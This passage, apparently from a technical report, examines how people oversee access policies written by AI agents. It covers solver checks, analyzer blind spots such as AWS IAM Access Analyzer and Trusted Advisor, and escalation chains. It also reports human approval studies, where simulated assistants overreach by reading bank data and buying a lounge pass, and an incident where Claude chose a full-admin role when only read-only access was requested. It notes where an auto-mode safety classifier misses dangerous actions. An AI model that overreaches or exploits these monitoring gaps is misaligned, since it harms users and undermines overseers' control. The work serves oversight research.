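A different model could provide the explanation, but it may make the same mistake as the first. Habib and colleagues' results give some idea of how often that happens. Their system used Qwen3.8-27B to turn 714 sentences from requirements documents into rules, and it made errors on 31. The system then used a template to put each rule into English, and a judge model decided whether the original sentence stated that rule. The system also ran some simple automatic checks for other signs of problems.

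This process found 26 of the 31 errors with Qwen as the judge and 24 with gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family. The second judge caught only one of the five errors that Qwen missed, so the two together still missed four.

Qwen missed five errors, including three of the four lost conditions. The question given to the judge helps explain this. Suppose a requirement lets students register for courses until registration closes, and the extracted rule is "students may register for courses". A judge asked whether the requirement states this rule could reasonably answer yes. To catch the lost deadline, it would also have to check whether the rule includes everything in the requirement. For the same reason, a proof of equivalence needs a check in each direction.

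Habib and colleagues also inserted 650 errors, and the judge found 94.6% of them. The errors included wrong resources, wrong users and permissions swapped with prohibitions, but no lost conditions, so the test doesn't show whether the judge would catch those.

A separate explainer also needs the right instructions. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided arguments for DeepSeek R1's answers. Its task was to argue that each answer was right, so it defended the wrong ones too. A model asked to explain why a policy is safe could likewise defend an unsafe one. Asking it what the policy allows beyond the original request would probably be more useful.

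### Checking the explanation against the policy

An overseer can check an explanation more rigorously by turning each claim into a question for a solver. To test the claim that subfolders are private, the solver would search for a file in a subfolder of `mp3s/A1` that the public can read. It would find one, and could return the unreleased demo as a counterexample. But someone has to translate each claim into logic. If a model does this and again treats the asterisk as stopping at a slash, it could give the solver the wrong question.

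This method also checks only what the explanation mentions. If the explanation left out subfolders, every claim in it could be true and the musician still wouldn't learn that the demos were public. To find omissions, a tool would have to start from the policy, for example by computing a list of findings and checking that the explanation covers each one.

Testing a policy with concrete requests avoids much of the translation. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to policies that a model has written from an application's code, comments and documentation. A model from a different family reads the same material and writes test requests, each with an expected verdict. The policy's own engine then decides each request, and the Reparo tool compares those decisions with the expected verdicts.

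In one example, a bookstore application lets publishers view their own books. A comment in the code also gives a publisher named Dante access to one book that belongs to William. "Publishers can view their own books" would be a fair summary of the rule, but a request by Dante to view William's book would reveal the exception. An overseer could then ask whether a comment in the code is a good enough reason to allow that access.

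The expected verdicts can be wrong too. Mostofa and colleagues manually checked 390 of the test requests and found 91.5% to 96.9% correct, depending on the group. They also warn that because the policy and the tests come from the same material, both can contain the same error, so agreement between them doesn't prove the policy is right. When the policy and a test disagree, Reparo first has the test-writing model reconsider the expected verdict. This corrects mistakes, but a model that rereads a misleading comment could also change a correct verdict to match a faulty policy.

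For two of the three policy languages in the experiment, OpenFGA and Rego, the test-writing model also receives the names and inputs that the policy uses. If those names and inputs don't distinguish one band's members from another's, the tests can't either.

An overseer can avoid wrong predictions by looking at the engine's actual verdicts. The choice of requests still matters, because an agent that treats the asterisk as stopping at a slash has no reason to test a subfolder. A program could instead take requests from the bucket's real list of files:

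| A member of the public tries to read | The engine's verdict |
|---|---|
| `mp3s/A1/single.mp3` | allowed |
| `mp3s/A1/unreleased/demo.mp3` | allowed |
| `mp3s/A2/single.mp3` | denied |
| `contracts/label.pdf` | denied |

The second row contradicts the agent's explanation, and the musician doesn't have to know anything about asterisks to notice it.

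## How can a formally correct analysis still mislead an overseer?

A correct proof can mislead an overseer who thinks it covers more than it does. For example, an analyzer might prove that a policy meets a requirement that is itself wrong, or that a bucket isn't "public" even though millions of people can reach it.

### Proving the wrong requirement

In the AutoCedar test with 200 cases, 19 of the 197 finished policies (9.6%) passed every check against a target that was wrong. Vatsa and colleagues break these errors down as follows:

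| Error in the target | Policies | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A floor includes requests that the reference denies | 16 | Allows too much |
| A ceiling excludes requests that the reference allows | 2 | Allows too little |
| Both | 1 | Allows some wrong requests and denies some right ones |

Seventeen of the policies granted access that they shouldn't have. The checks couldn't catch this and would have rejected the correct policy in these cases, because a correct policy fails the check if the floor contains a request that should be denied. AutoCedar then instructs the model to loosen the policy.

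The shared-album example contains an easily missed mistake of this kind. In the researchers' run, the approved condition for the sentence about the producer was `principal.isProducer`, which is true of anyone marked as a producer, whichever album they worked on. If the app later hosts a second album, that album's producer can download the first one too. The policy passed all seven checks because the target contained the same condition.

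Vatsa and colleagues use this condition to show how a reviewer can correct a target. AutoCedar withdraws approval of that condition, adds each album's producer to the schema, and prompts for a new condition. The other conditions stay approved, and the solver checks the new policy against the whole revised target. A correction therefore takes little work, but someone still has to notice the mistake.

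The target can also be incomplete. AutoCedar checks only the types of action that the requirements allow or restrict. Suppose the app's schema includes deleting tracks, which the musician's document never mentions. If the model adds a rule that lets anyone delete a track, the policy will still pass, even though the document says everything else is denied. None of the 19 errors came from this. A tool could close this gap by proving that the policy denies every request for an action the document doesn't mention.

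Generic checks, such as whether a condition allows some requests but not all, don't need a target but catch far fewer errors. For a rate limit, AutoCedar's additional check confirms only that the condition mentions the counter and the threshold, so a rule that allows downloads after the tenth instead of up to the tenth could pass.

The musician's storage policy could pass such checks, because it allows some requests but not all, and still do the reverse of what the musician wants. With Resource in place of NotResource, it makes the contracts public and blocks the songs.

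### What IAM Access Analyzer leaves out

A proof covers only what the analyzer models. IAM Access Analyzer, which lists who outside an account can reach its resources, leaves out several things that an overseer might expect it to include. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes these limits:

| What the analyzer leaves out | What an overseer might wrongly believe |
|---|---|
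| The users, roles and limits in the other account | Somebody in that account can use the access now |
| Some of the conditions in a policy | The access is as wide as the finding suggests |
| Access by AWS's own services and internal service accounts | An empty list means that nothing outside the account has access |
| Recent changes that it hasn't yet analyzed | The list describes the current policy |

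AWS gives good reasons for ignoring the state of another account. The other account's owner has a right to privacy, and a customer should know about possible access even if nobody can use it yet. The analyzer also checks only certain condition keys, the fields that a condition can test. AWS sensibly prefers keys that outsiders can't directly influence, since a condition gives little protection if the requester can choose the value it tests. When the analyzer can't fully determine whether a statement grants outside access, it reports the access anyway. AWS says such cases are rare.

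These choices mostly make access look wider than it is. Leaving out service identities makes it look narrower, because a policy can grant a service identity access without producing a finding. An overseer therefore can't rely on the findings to learn which AWS services can read a bucket.

An overseer who checks the analyzer five minutes after an agent edits a policy may see correct findings about the old policy. The analyzer can take up to 30 minutes to update its external findings. A change to an organization-wide resource control policy doesn't trigger a new scan of the affected resource, so the finding may stay out of date until the next periodic scan, which happens within 24 hours.

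An empty list of external findings also doesn't show who has access inside the organization. To check that, a customer has to set up a separate analyzer and choose which resources it monitors. That analyzer can't produce findings for an organization with more than 70,000 users and roles, so larger organizations have to check internal access another way.

A tool can also mislead by the way it displays a result. Trusted Advisor, another AWS tool, warns customers about publicly exposed storage buckets. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Trusted Advisor flaw allowed public S3 buckets to go unflagged*, researchers at Fog Security found that the tool could report an exposed bucket as safe if the bucket's configuration blocked the tool from reading the bucket's settings. An attacker with stolen credentials could have used this flaw to hide an exposure, and an administrator could have triggered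 it by accident.

AWS fixed the problem in June 2025 and emailed customers. Fog Security's founder thought the email understated the severity, and his test account never received it. In August, AWS changed the warning for a bucket whose policy it can't check or evaluate from yellow to red. This is a good way to handle "unknown", because a customer has to investigate a red result but could easily take a missing warning as proof that the bucket is private.

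### Access gained in several steps

An analyzer can correctly prove that a role has very few permissions when its holder can use them to gain many more. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, give an example with three roles:

- R1 can take on R2.
- R2 can take on R3.
- R3 can attach policies to R1.

Someone who starts with role R1 can gain an administrator's permissions by switching to R2, then to R3, and then attaching a more powerful policy to R1. R1's own policy looks harmless because it only allows switching to R2.

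A program can find this chain by collecting all the roles that the person can reach. Let T₀ contain only R1, and let each later set add the roles that can be taken on from the set before it:

$$T_0=\{R1\},\quad T_1=\{R1,R2\},\quad T_2=\{R1,R2,R3\},\quad T_3=T_2$$

The program stops when the set reaches a fixed point, meaning it no longer grows. It can then check whether any role in the final set can edit another role's policies. A check of R1 alone would stop at T₀.

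Xu and colleagues at AWS built Security Invariants, a tool that looks for such chains in AWS services before launch. It takes a snapshot of the accounts and draws a graph with resources as points and access as arrows. Zelkova determines which arrows exist, and a second program searches the graph for patterns that break a security rule. The tool can analyze more than 600 million resources in 24 hours.

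The teams that built the services marked 7.0% of the tool's findings as not useful: 5.2% because another safeguard already dealt with the problem, 1.7% because they concerned test resources, and only 0.1% because the tool was mistaken. These are good results, but they cover all of the tool's checks, including those for missing encryption and missing logs, so they aren't an accuracy rate for escalation chains. They also measure only false alarms. To learn how many chains the tool misses, the researchers would need to test it on accounts in which they already knew every chain.

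A snapshot's arrows show what the current policies allow, so the graph also goes out of date once R1 has a new policy. In *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, Shevrin and Margalit (2023) use model checking, in which a program explores the states that a system can reach through a series of actions. They found existing misconfigurations in real AWS environments. Their program can detect multi-step attacks in under a minute in setups with tens of accounts and hundreds of resources. That is fast enough for a review of one team's policies, though these setups are far smaller than the ones AWS scans.

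Both methods require the relevant policies, which an outside reviewer may not be allowed to see in full. *TAC* (2023) describes two detectors for this problem. One combines a fixed-point analysis with 219 templates and requires the complete configuration. The other starts from a partial configuration and selects what further information to query.

Some chains involve turning off a safety setting. S3's Block Public Access feature overrides any policy that would make a bucket public. But AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* warns that someone who can edit a bucket's policy could add a rule that lets them turn off the bucket's setting. The musician's assistant has permission to edit the policy. AWS therefore recommends applying the setting to the whole account, so that it still blocks public policies if someone turns it off for one bucket.

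Information can also spread without any change to a policy. Suppose the musician's assistant can't edit policies but can read the contracts and upload lyrics. The analyzer correctly proves that the public can't read anything in `contracts/`. The assistant then copies a contract to `lyrics/A1/notes.txt`, which the public can read.

An analyzer has to follow the data as well as the permissions to find such leaks. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) presents a way to do this for networks of connected devices. The method considers all the policies and possible interactions between devices together, and builds a graph of where information can go. According to the paper, nobody had previously verified information flow for cloud-based device policies.

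### Rules that somebody adds later

A property proved about a policy can also stop holding when someone adds a rule. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) notes that verification usually assumes a complete policy, and argues for checking which properties will still hold if people extend it.

The musician's one-rule and two-rule policies, for example, are equivalent on their own, but only the two-rule version keeps `contracts/label.pdf` private if an agent later adds a rule that lets everyone read the whole bucket. An analyzer could test for this by adding a rule that allows everything and checking whether the contract is still private. If it is, it will stay private no matter which Allow rules are added, unless someone removes the Deny rule.

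### When is a bucket "public"?

The word "public" sounds as if it needs no definition, but an analyzer has to draw a line somewhere. D’Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, explain how AWS draws it for network addresses. Zelkova first sets aside access for trusted entities, such as a specific account. It then counts the addresses that can still make at least one allowed request. A policy is public if there are more than

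$$2^{32-8}=2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$$

The limit is the size of a "/8" block, in which the first 8 of an address's 32 bits are fixed. AWS chose it after talking with customers, because a single company may own a block that large. Without this allowance, the analyzer could wrongly label a company's private bucket as public.

In the researchers' example, a bucket's policy lets users named Alice connect from one range of addresses and users named Bob from another, and a Deny rule blocks half of Alice's range. After setting aside a rule for a specific account, Zelkova divides the addresses into three groups:

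| Address range | Addresses | Access |
|---|---|---|
| `14.0.0.0/8` | 16,777,216 | Denied to everyone |
| `15.0.0.0/8` | 16,777,216 | Allowed to users named Alice |
| `20.0.0.0/7` | 33,554,432 | Allowed to users named Bob |

The policy allows access from 50,331,648 addresses, which is over the limit, so it is public. If the owner deletes Bob's rule, exactly 16,777,216 addresses remain. That is within the limit, so the address count no longer makes the policy public. But AWS doesn't assign usernames, so anyone at those addresses could create a user named Alice in their own account. An overseer would therefore be wrong to take "not public" to mean "only our staff".

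The limit is far higher for IPv6, the newer, longer type of internet address. According to AWS's documentation, an IPv6 range has to be broader than /32 to make a bucket policy public. A /32 range leaves 96 of the 128 bits free, so it contains 2⁹⁶ addresses, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

AWS also treats access for a fixed account or organization as non-public, however many people belong to it. The label doesn't help the musician either, because the bucket is public on purpose and is labeled public whether or not strangers can read the demos.

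Two AWS tools can give different results for the same bucket. If a policy lets everyone perform an action that S3 doesn't support, Block Public Access classifies the bucket as public because AWS might add the action later, while Access Analyzer may not classify it as public. Neither tool has made a logical error, but an overseer who sees only one result wouldn't know about the other. AWS recommends removing the unsupported action.

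A tool should therefore show the access that a label summarizes. "Users named Alice can connect from 16,777,216 addresses" is longer than "not public", but it gives the overseer a specific permission to object to.

### When is access "new"?

A check for new access looks only for requests that the new policy allows and the old policy denied, so its result depends on the old policy. If the old policy allowed every request, any replacement would pass. Suppose a developer's old policy allows reading every file in a company's account, and an agent replaces it with one that allows reading everything except the payroll files. The check passes because the new policy is stricter, but the developer can still read the contracts and customer records.

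Repeated approvals can also make excess access look normal. If the musician approved the agent's change from `A1` to `A*` despite a warning, the version with the public archive would become the baseline. Every later edit that kept the archive public would pass, and a new overseer would see no warning. Comparing each version with a fixed upper limit prevents this if the limit is right. Without such a limit, an overseer should occasionally review everything the policy allows, not just the latest change.

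### A nearly perfect score can hide a serious omission

PolicySummarizer compares a short summary with the exact set of file names that a policy opens, using the Jaccard similarity. If the policy opens n names and the summary leaves out k of them but adds none, the score is

$$J=\frac{n-k}{n}=1-\frac{k}{n}$$

This works well when n is small, but PolicySummarizer counts every possible name of up to 100 characters, including names of files that will never exist. The pattern `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` has 12 fixed characters, which leaves up to 88 for the asterisk. With 95 printable characters to choose from, the number of matching names is

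$$1+95+95^2+\dots+95^{88}\approx 1.1\times10^{174}$$

Each additional character multiplies the number of names by 95, so about 99% of the names in this total are exactly 100 characters long. A real file name such as `mp3s/A1/single.mp3` has 18 characters. The score therefore depends almost entirely on long strings of random characters.

Suppose the agent also makes one contract public by adding `contracts/label.pdf` to the NotResource list, and the summary leaves it out. Here k is 1 and n is about 1.1 × 10¹⁷⁴, so the score falls short of 1 by about 9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵. The same calculation gives the scores for other omissions from a summary of the musician's policy:

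| What the summary leaves out | Score |
|---|---|
| The one public contract | 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵ |
| Every song in `mp3s/A1/unreleased/` | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² |
| All the lyrics | 0.9999 |
| Songs in all subfolders | 0.39 |
| All the songs | 0.0001 |

The score barely changes if the summary leaves out all the lyrics, but it drops almost to zero if the summary leaves out all the songs. This is because the lyrics pattern has two more fixed characters than the song pattern, so it matches about 95², or 9,025, times fewer names. The difference doesn't depend on how many songs and lyrics the musician has, or how private they are.

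The score does catch some errors. If a model treated the asterisk as stopping at a slash, its summary would leave out all subfolders and score 0.39, which a threshold of 0.8 would reject. But a summary that left out only the folder of unreleased demos would easily pass.

Vatsa and colleagues advise setting the threshold to exactly 1 for high-assurance reviews, and treating summaries accepted at lower thresholds as guidance for exploration. In their benchmark, 46 of the 546 summaries of AWS policies scored at least 0.95 but less than 1 when the model worked from sample names. Only three did when it worked directly from the exact pattern, which is now the tool's default method. An overseer can't tell from the score alone whether those summaries were wrong about something trivial or something sensitive.

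Even a threshold of 1 needs careful programming. Computers usually store fractions with about 16 significant digits, so a program that divided the two counts would round the scores for the missing contract and the missing demos to exactly 1 and accept both summaries. Comparing the counts as whole numbers avoids this.

The length limit can also hide omissions. Vatsa and colleagues use 100 characters for AWS and 250 for Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which they chose to cover the resource names in their data. If a rule grants access to a folder whose path is longer than 100 characters, none of its files count, so the summary could leave out the whole folder and still score exactly 1. Raising the limit would bring those files into the count, but it wouldn't make the score more sensitive to the lyrics, because the number of song names would grow just as fast.

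A solver can instead check whether the two patterns are equivalent, with no limit on length. Vatsa and colleagues chose a similarity score partly because an equivalence check fails even if the patterns differ by a single name. A similarity score is reasonable for measuring how well a model simplifies patterns, but a strict check is better for an overseer because that single name could be the contract. If the check fails, the tool can show the names that the summary left out.

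### What should a report say about its own coverage?

An honest report would give the overseer the result together with the limits that could change their decision. Here is what it might contain for the musician's original two-rule policy, if the assistant can edit the policy:

| Topic | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Result | Anyone can read `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` and `lyrics/A1/*.txt`, including files in subfolders. |
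| Requirement | Nobody has approved a precise requirement, so this result describes the policy but doesn't show that it is what you wanted. |
| Policies and time | The analysis covers the bucket's policy as it stood at 14:05. It leaves out policies attached to users and roles. |
| Actions | The analysis covers reading, uploading and deleting files. It leaves out changes to the bucket's settings. |
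| Meaning of "anyone" | Any person or program, from any network address, without logging in. |
| Later changes | The result holds only while the policy stays the same. Your assistant can edit it. |
| Unanswered questions | None. The solver finished every check. |
| Accuracy of the summary | The solver proved that the summary matches the policy for file names of any length. |

Each entry should come from the analysis itself, because a standard disclaimer would be the same for a safe policy and a dangerous one. For example, an overseer who read "This tool may not detect all risks" wouldn't learn that the assistant can edit the policy.

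A report that covers many resources should include the number the tool checked. Trusted Advisor lists only the resources it flags, but it also gives the total number it evaluated, and in October 2025 AWS added a note to several of its checks explaining this. A customer with 50 buckets who sees no warnings and a total of 40 would know that ten were not checked.

The musician can act on some of the entries before approving the policy. Removing the assistant's permission to edit the policy would eliminate one way for the result to become false, and moving the demos outside `mp3s/A1/` would make them private without changing the rules.

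## Do overseers act on what they are shown?

An accurate report on a policy protects the musician only if they refuse or change the policy when the report shows a problem. Someone can understand what a permission allows and still grant it because they want the result or refusing seems like more trouble. The comprehension experiments described earlier mostly tested what people thought a policy allowed, so they provide little evidence about what people would approve.

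### A simulated day with an AI assistant

Yan, whose tool-labeling test came up earlier, also ran an experiment on approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a scripted assistant as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass.

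One group approved or denied every action. A second group shared the work with an AI model, which let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Every prompt described the action in plain language and included any amount or recipient, so participants had little to misunderstand.

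| | Approved every action | Shared with a model | Set standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After adjusting for the mix and order of actions, Yan found that people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the greater chance of a false positive when running several tests. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions through.

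Most of the rules settled nothing in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the decision came back to them during the day:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

A person approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. When a prompt about overreach appeared, people with standing rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action and 46.1% in the group with the model. These rates aren't quite comparable, because anyone who chose "never" saw no prompt. But even if every "never" counts as a refusal, 60.4% of the overreach actions ran in the group with standing rules. Yan's data don't show why people with rules were more lenient.

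Some approvals went against participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about what an assistant should do without asking. In 56 cases, a participant with standing rules had answered "never" to an example and later received a prompt about a similar action. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases.

An approval isn't necessarily a mistake, because "overreach" here means that nobody requested the action, and a traveler might want $12 insurance. Participants approved one of the seven actions, calling the airport to confirm the flight, in 98 of 109 prompts. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, so that action doesn't explain the gap between the groups.

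The group with the model most closely resembles an overseer with an analyzer. The model passed every overreach action to a person, and people still approved nearly half. If a flag only leads to a prompt, people can approve overreach this often even when the analyzer misses nothing. But the prompts didn't recommend an answer, and a warning with a reason might have worked better.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups, so this feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they had stopped.

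The experiment has several limits. It simulated a single day with no real money or data at stake, and Yan, the paper's only author, decided which actions counted as overreach. The groups differed in several ways at once, so writing the rules may not be what made people lenient. Yan also recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone after random assignment ended. That probably didn't create the result, because the gaps were larger (25.0 and 19.0 points) among the 94 people who were randomly assigned. The participants also wrote their own rules. Someone who receives an agent-written policy hasn't thought through its choices, and could be more suspicious or less attentive.

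### What does a 93% approval rate show?

Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. The figure comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by Anthropic about its own agent. The post mentions the figure in passing, without giving the number of users or prompts behind it. A newer Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a rate of 97%.

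It is tempting to conclude that users don't read the prompts. But suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user should refuse 70 of them. Two very different reviewers would have the same approval rate:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the 70 bad requests | 93% | 70 |
| Refuses 70 requests at random | 93% | about 5 |

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To tell the two reviewers apart, researchers have to include requests they know are bad.

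Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in a study of 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

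This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own systems might do better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was found by comparing different people rather than by following one person through a session. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default.

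Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger. But the difference suggests that an overseer may pay more attention to one access policy presented as a decision about the whole project than to the same permissions spread over 50 prompts.

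Frequent prompts also lead people to write broad rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permit almost anything. For example, `Bash(python:*)` lets any Python program run, and a Python program can do nearly everything a user can. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", but they faced prompts for only one short day.

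### Reviewing permissions that people already hold

Many organizations must regularly check whether their staff still need the access they have. In these access reviews, a manager or another responsible person confirms or revokes each permission. Kern's (2026) dissertation on the quality of access policies describes a large telecommunications company's review of 71,464 permissions. Reviewers confirmed 93.9% of them, revoked 1.2% and left the rest undecided.

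For comparison, ten specialists interviewed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. That estimate isn't a measurement of this company, so the gap doesn't show how many permissions its reviewers should have revoked. But when a program compared some of the reviewers' decisions with predictions based on their colleagues' past decisions, it flagged 33 confirmations as suspicious, and the company's experts agreed that 30 of them were errors.

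Baumer and colleagues then tested reviewers on permissions for which the correct decision was known. They asked 102 students, mostly in business informatics and IT security, to manage an imaginary marketing department and review 160 permissions. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a one-page description of each team's work contained enough information to decide every case. One group started with "accept" preselected for every permission, another with "reject", and a third with nothing selected.

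| Preselected answer | Permissions kept (correct share: 50%) | Excessive permissions among those kept | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

Preselecting "reject" made people revoke more permissions, including more that the staff needed, so their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers also regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer happened to be right. Of the permissions people kept, 17.8% were excessive when the preselected answer was right and 23.8% when it was wrong. An analyzer's advice might have a larger effect, since these preselections were the same for every permission and so carried no information.

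The students tended to keep permissions even though nobody would have complained if they had revoked one. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people prefer to leave things as they are. Real reviewers have another reason to approve. If they wrongly revoke a permission, someone soon can't work and knows whom to blame. A wrong approval usually goes unnoticed, and everyone who approved the permission before shares the responsibility.

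An overseer reviewing a new agent-written policy is in a somewhat different position, because nobody has the access yet. But if the agent has already built a working application around the policy, rejecting the policy would break the application, so the pressure to approve is much the same.

A better display may speed up reviews more than it improves their accuracy. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) compared their own review interface with two commercial systems in an exploratory test with 340 participants. Their interface made reviews more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

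Requiring reviewers to give a reason for each approval doesn't guarantee that they think about it either. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues about an organization that required a note for every permission a reviewer confirmed. One reviewer there typed question marks into every note.

### What should an analyzer block?

These results favor blocking some policy changes outright instead of asking a person about all of them. Suppose agents propose D dangerous changes. If automatic limits block a share b of them, and reviewers refuse a share c of the rest, the number that get through is

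$$D(1-b)(1-c)$$

If reviewers refuse 13.6% of dangerous changes, the rate among Anthropic's testers, about 86 out of 100 get through when there are no automatic limits. Limits that block half of the changes reduce this to about 43. Without limits, reviewers would have to refuse 57% to get the same result. The 13.6% comes from shell commands rather than policies, so the example shows only how much a limit can help when reviewers miss most problems.

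Blocking what a limit forbids can also stop necessary actions. In Yan's experiment, the 16 "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones. Ten of the rules covered private information that the assistant never needed, and they stopped 20 overreach actions and no necessary ones. The other six covered spending, sending or deleting, and half of the 22 actions they stopped were necessary. An automatic block therefore works best for access that has no legitimate use, such as letting the public read the musician's contracts.

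This suggests the following division for an analyzer that checks agent-written policies:

| What the analyzer finds | What should happen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The policy breaks a limit that someone has approved | Block it and give the agent a counterexample | A legitimate exception has to wait until someone changes the limit |
| The new version allows exactly the same requests | Accept it without a prompt | The versions may behave differently after later changes |
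| The new version only removes access | Test the application before accepting it | The tests take time and may miss a rarely used function |
| The new version adds access within the limits | Ask a person, with examples of what becomes possible | The change waits, and frequent questions wear down attention |
| The solver can't reach an answer | Hold the change for a person | Some harmless changes wait too |

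A block disrupts little work if the agent can fix the problem itself. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. Auto mode refers the matter to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent that receives a counterexample could narrow its policy in the same way, as long as it can't edit the limit that the policy is checked against.

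Asking a person takes longer. Participants in Yan's standing-rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt, but an agent working overnight could wait hours for someone to see the question. Unnecessary questions also take up people's attention, which is a good reason to accept provably equivalent versions without asking.

An analyzer can prove that a policy breaks a written limit, but many mistakes don't break one. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. If an organization allows agents to assign that role for other work, only comparing the role with the request would reveal the mistake.

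Auto mode makes this kind of comparison, but less reliably than a solver checks a limit. Its first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. A second, more careful stage reduced this to 0.4%, but the two stages together missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. An organization could use such a classifier to choose which policies a person should review, but a policy that passes may still permit more than was requested.

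The question should also go to someone who can answer it. Kern proposes a system that applies some policy changes automatically and sends others to people with the relevant knowledge, such as a department head who knows what the staff do or a system administrator who knows what a permission does. In the test, however, a program stood in for these people and rejected 20% of the proposed changes, so it didn't show how well real experts would decide.

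Parkinson and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a similar division for the permissions an agent requests while it works. The system would always refuse certain combinations, such as reading untrusted content, holding sensitive data and being able to send data out, all in one session. Otherwise, the agent could obtain temporary permissions without asking until it used up a limited budget. The owner would then get a single combined request. The owner would also decide on lasting changes.

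Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. An organization that relies on such reviews could measure them as Anthropic measured its testers, by occasionally adding a policy with a known fault to the queue and counting how often reviewers reject it. The organization would have to ensure that the faulty policy didn't take effect even if a reviewer approved it.
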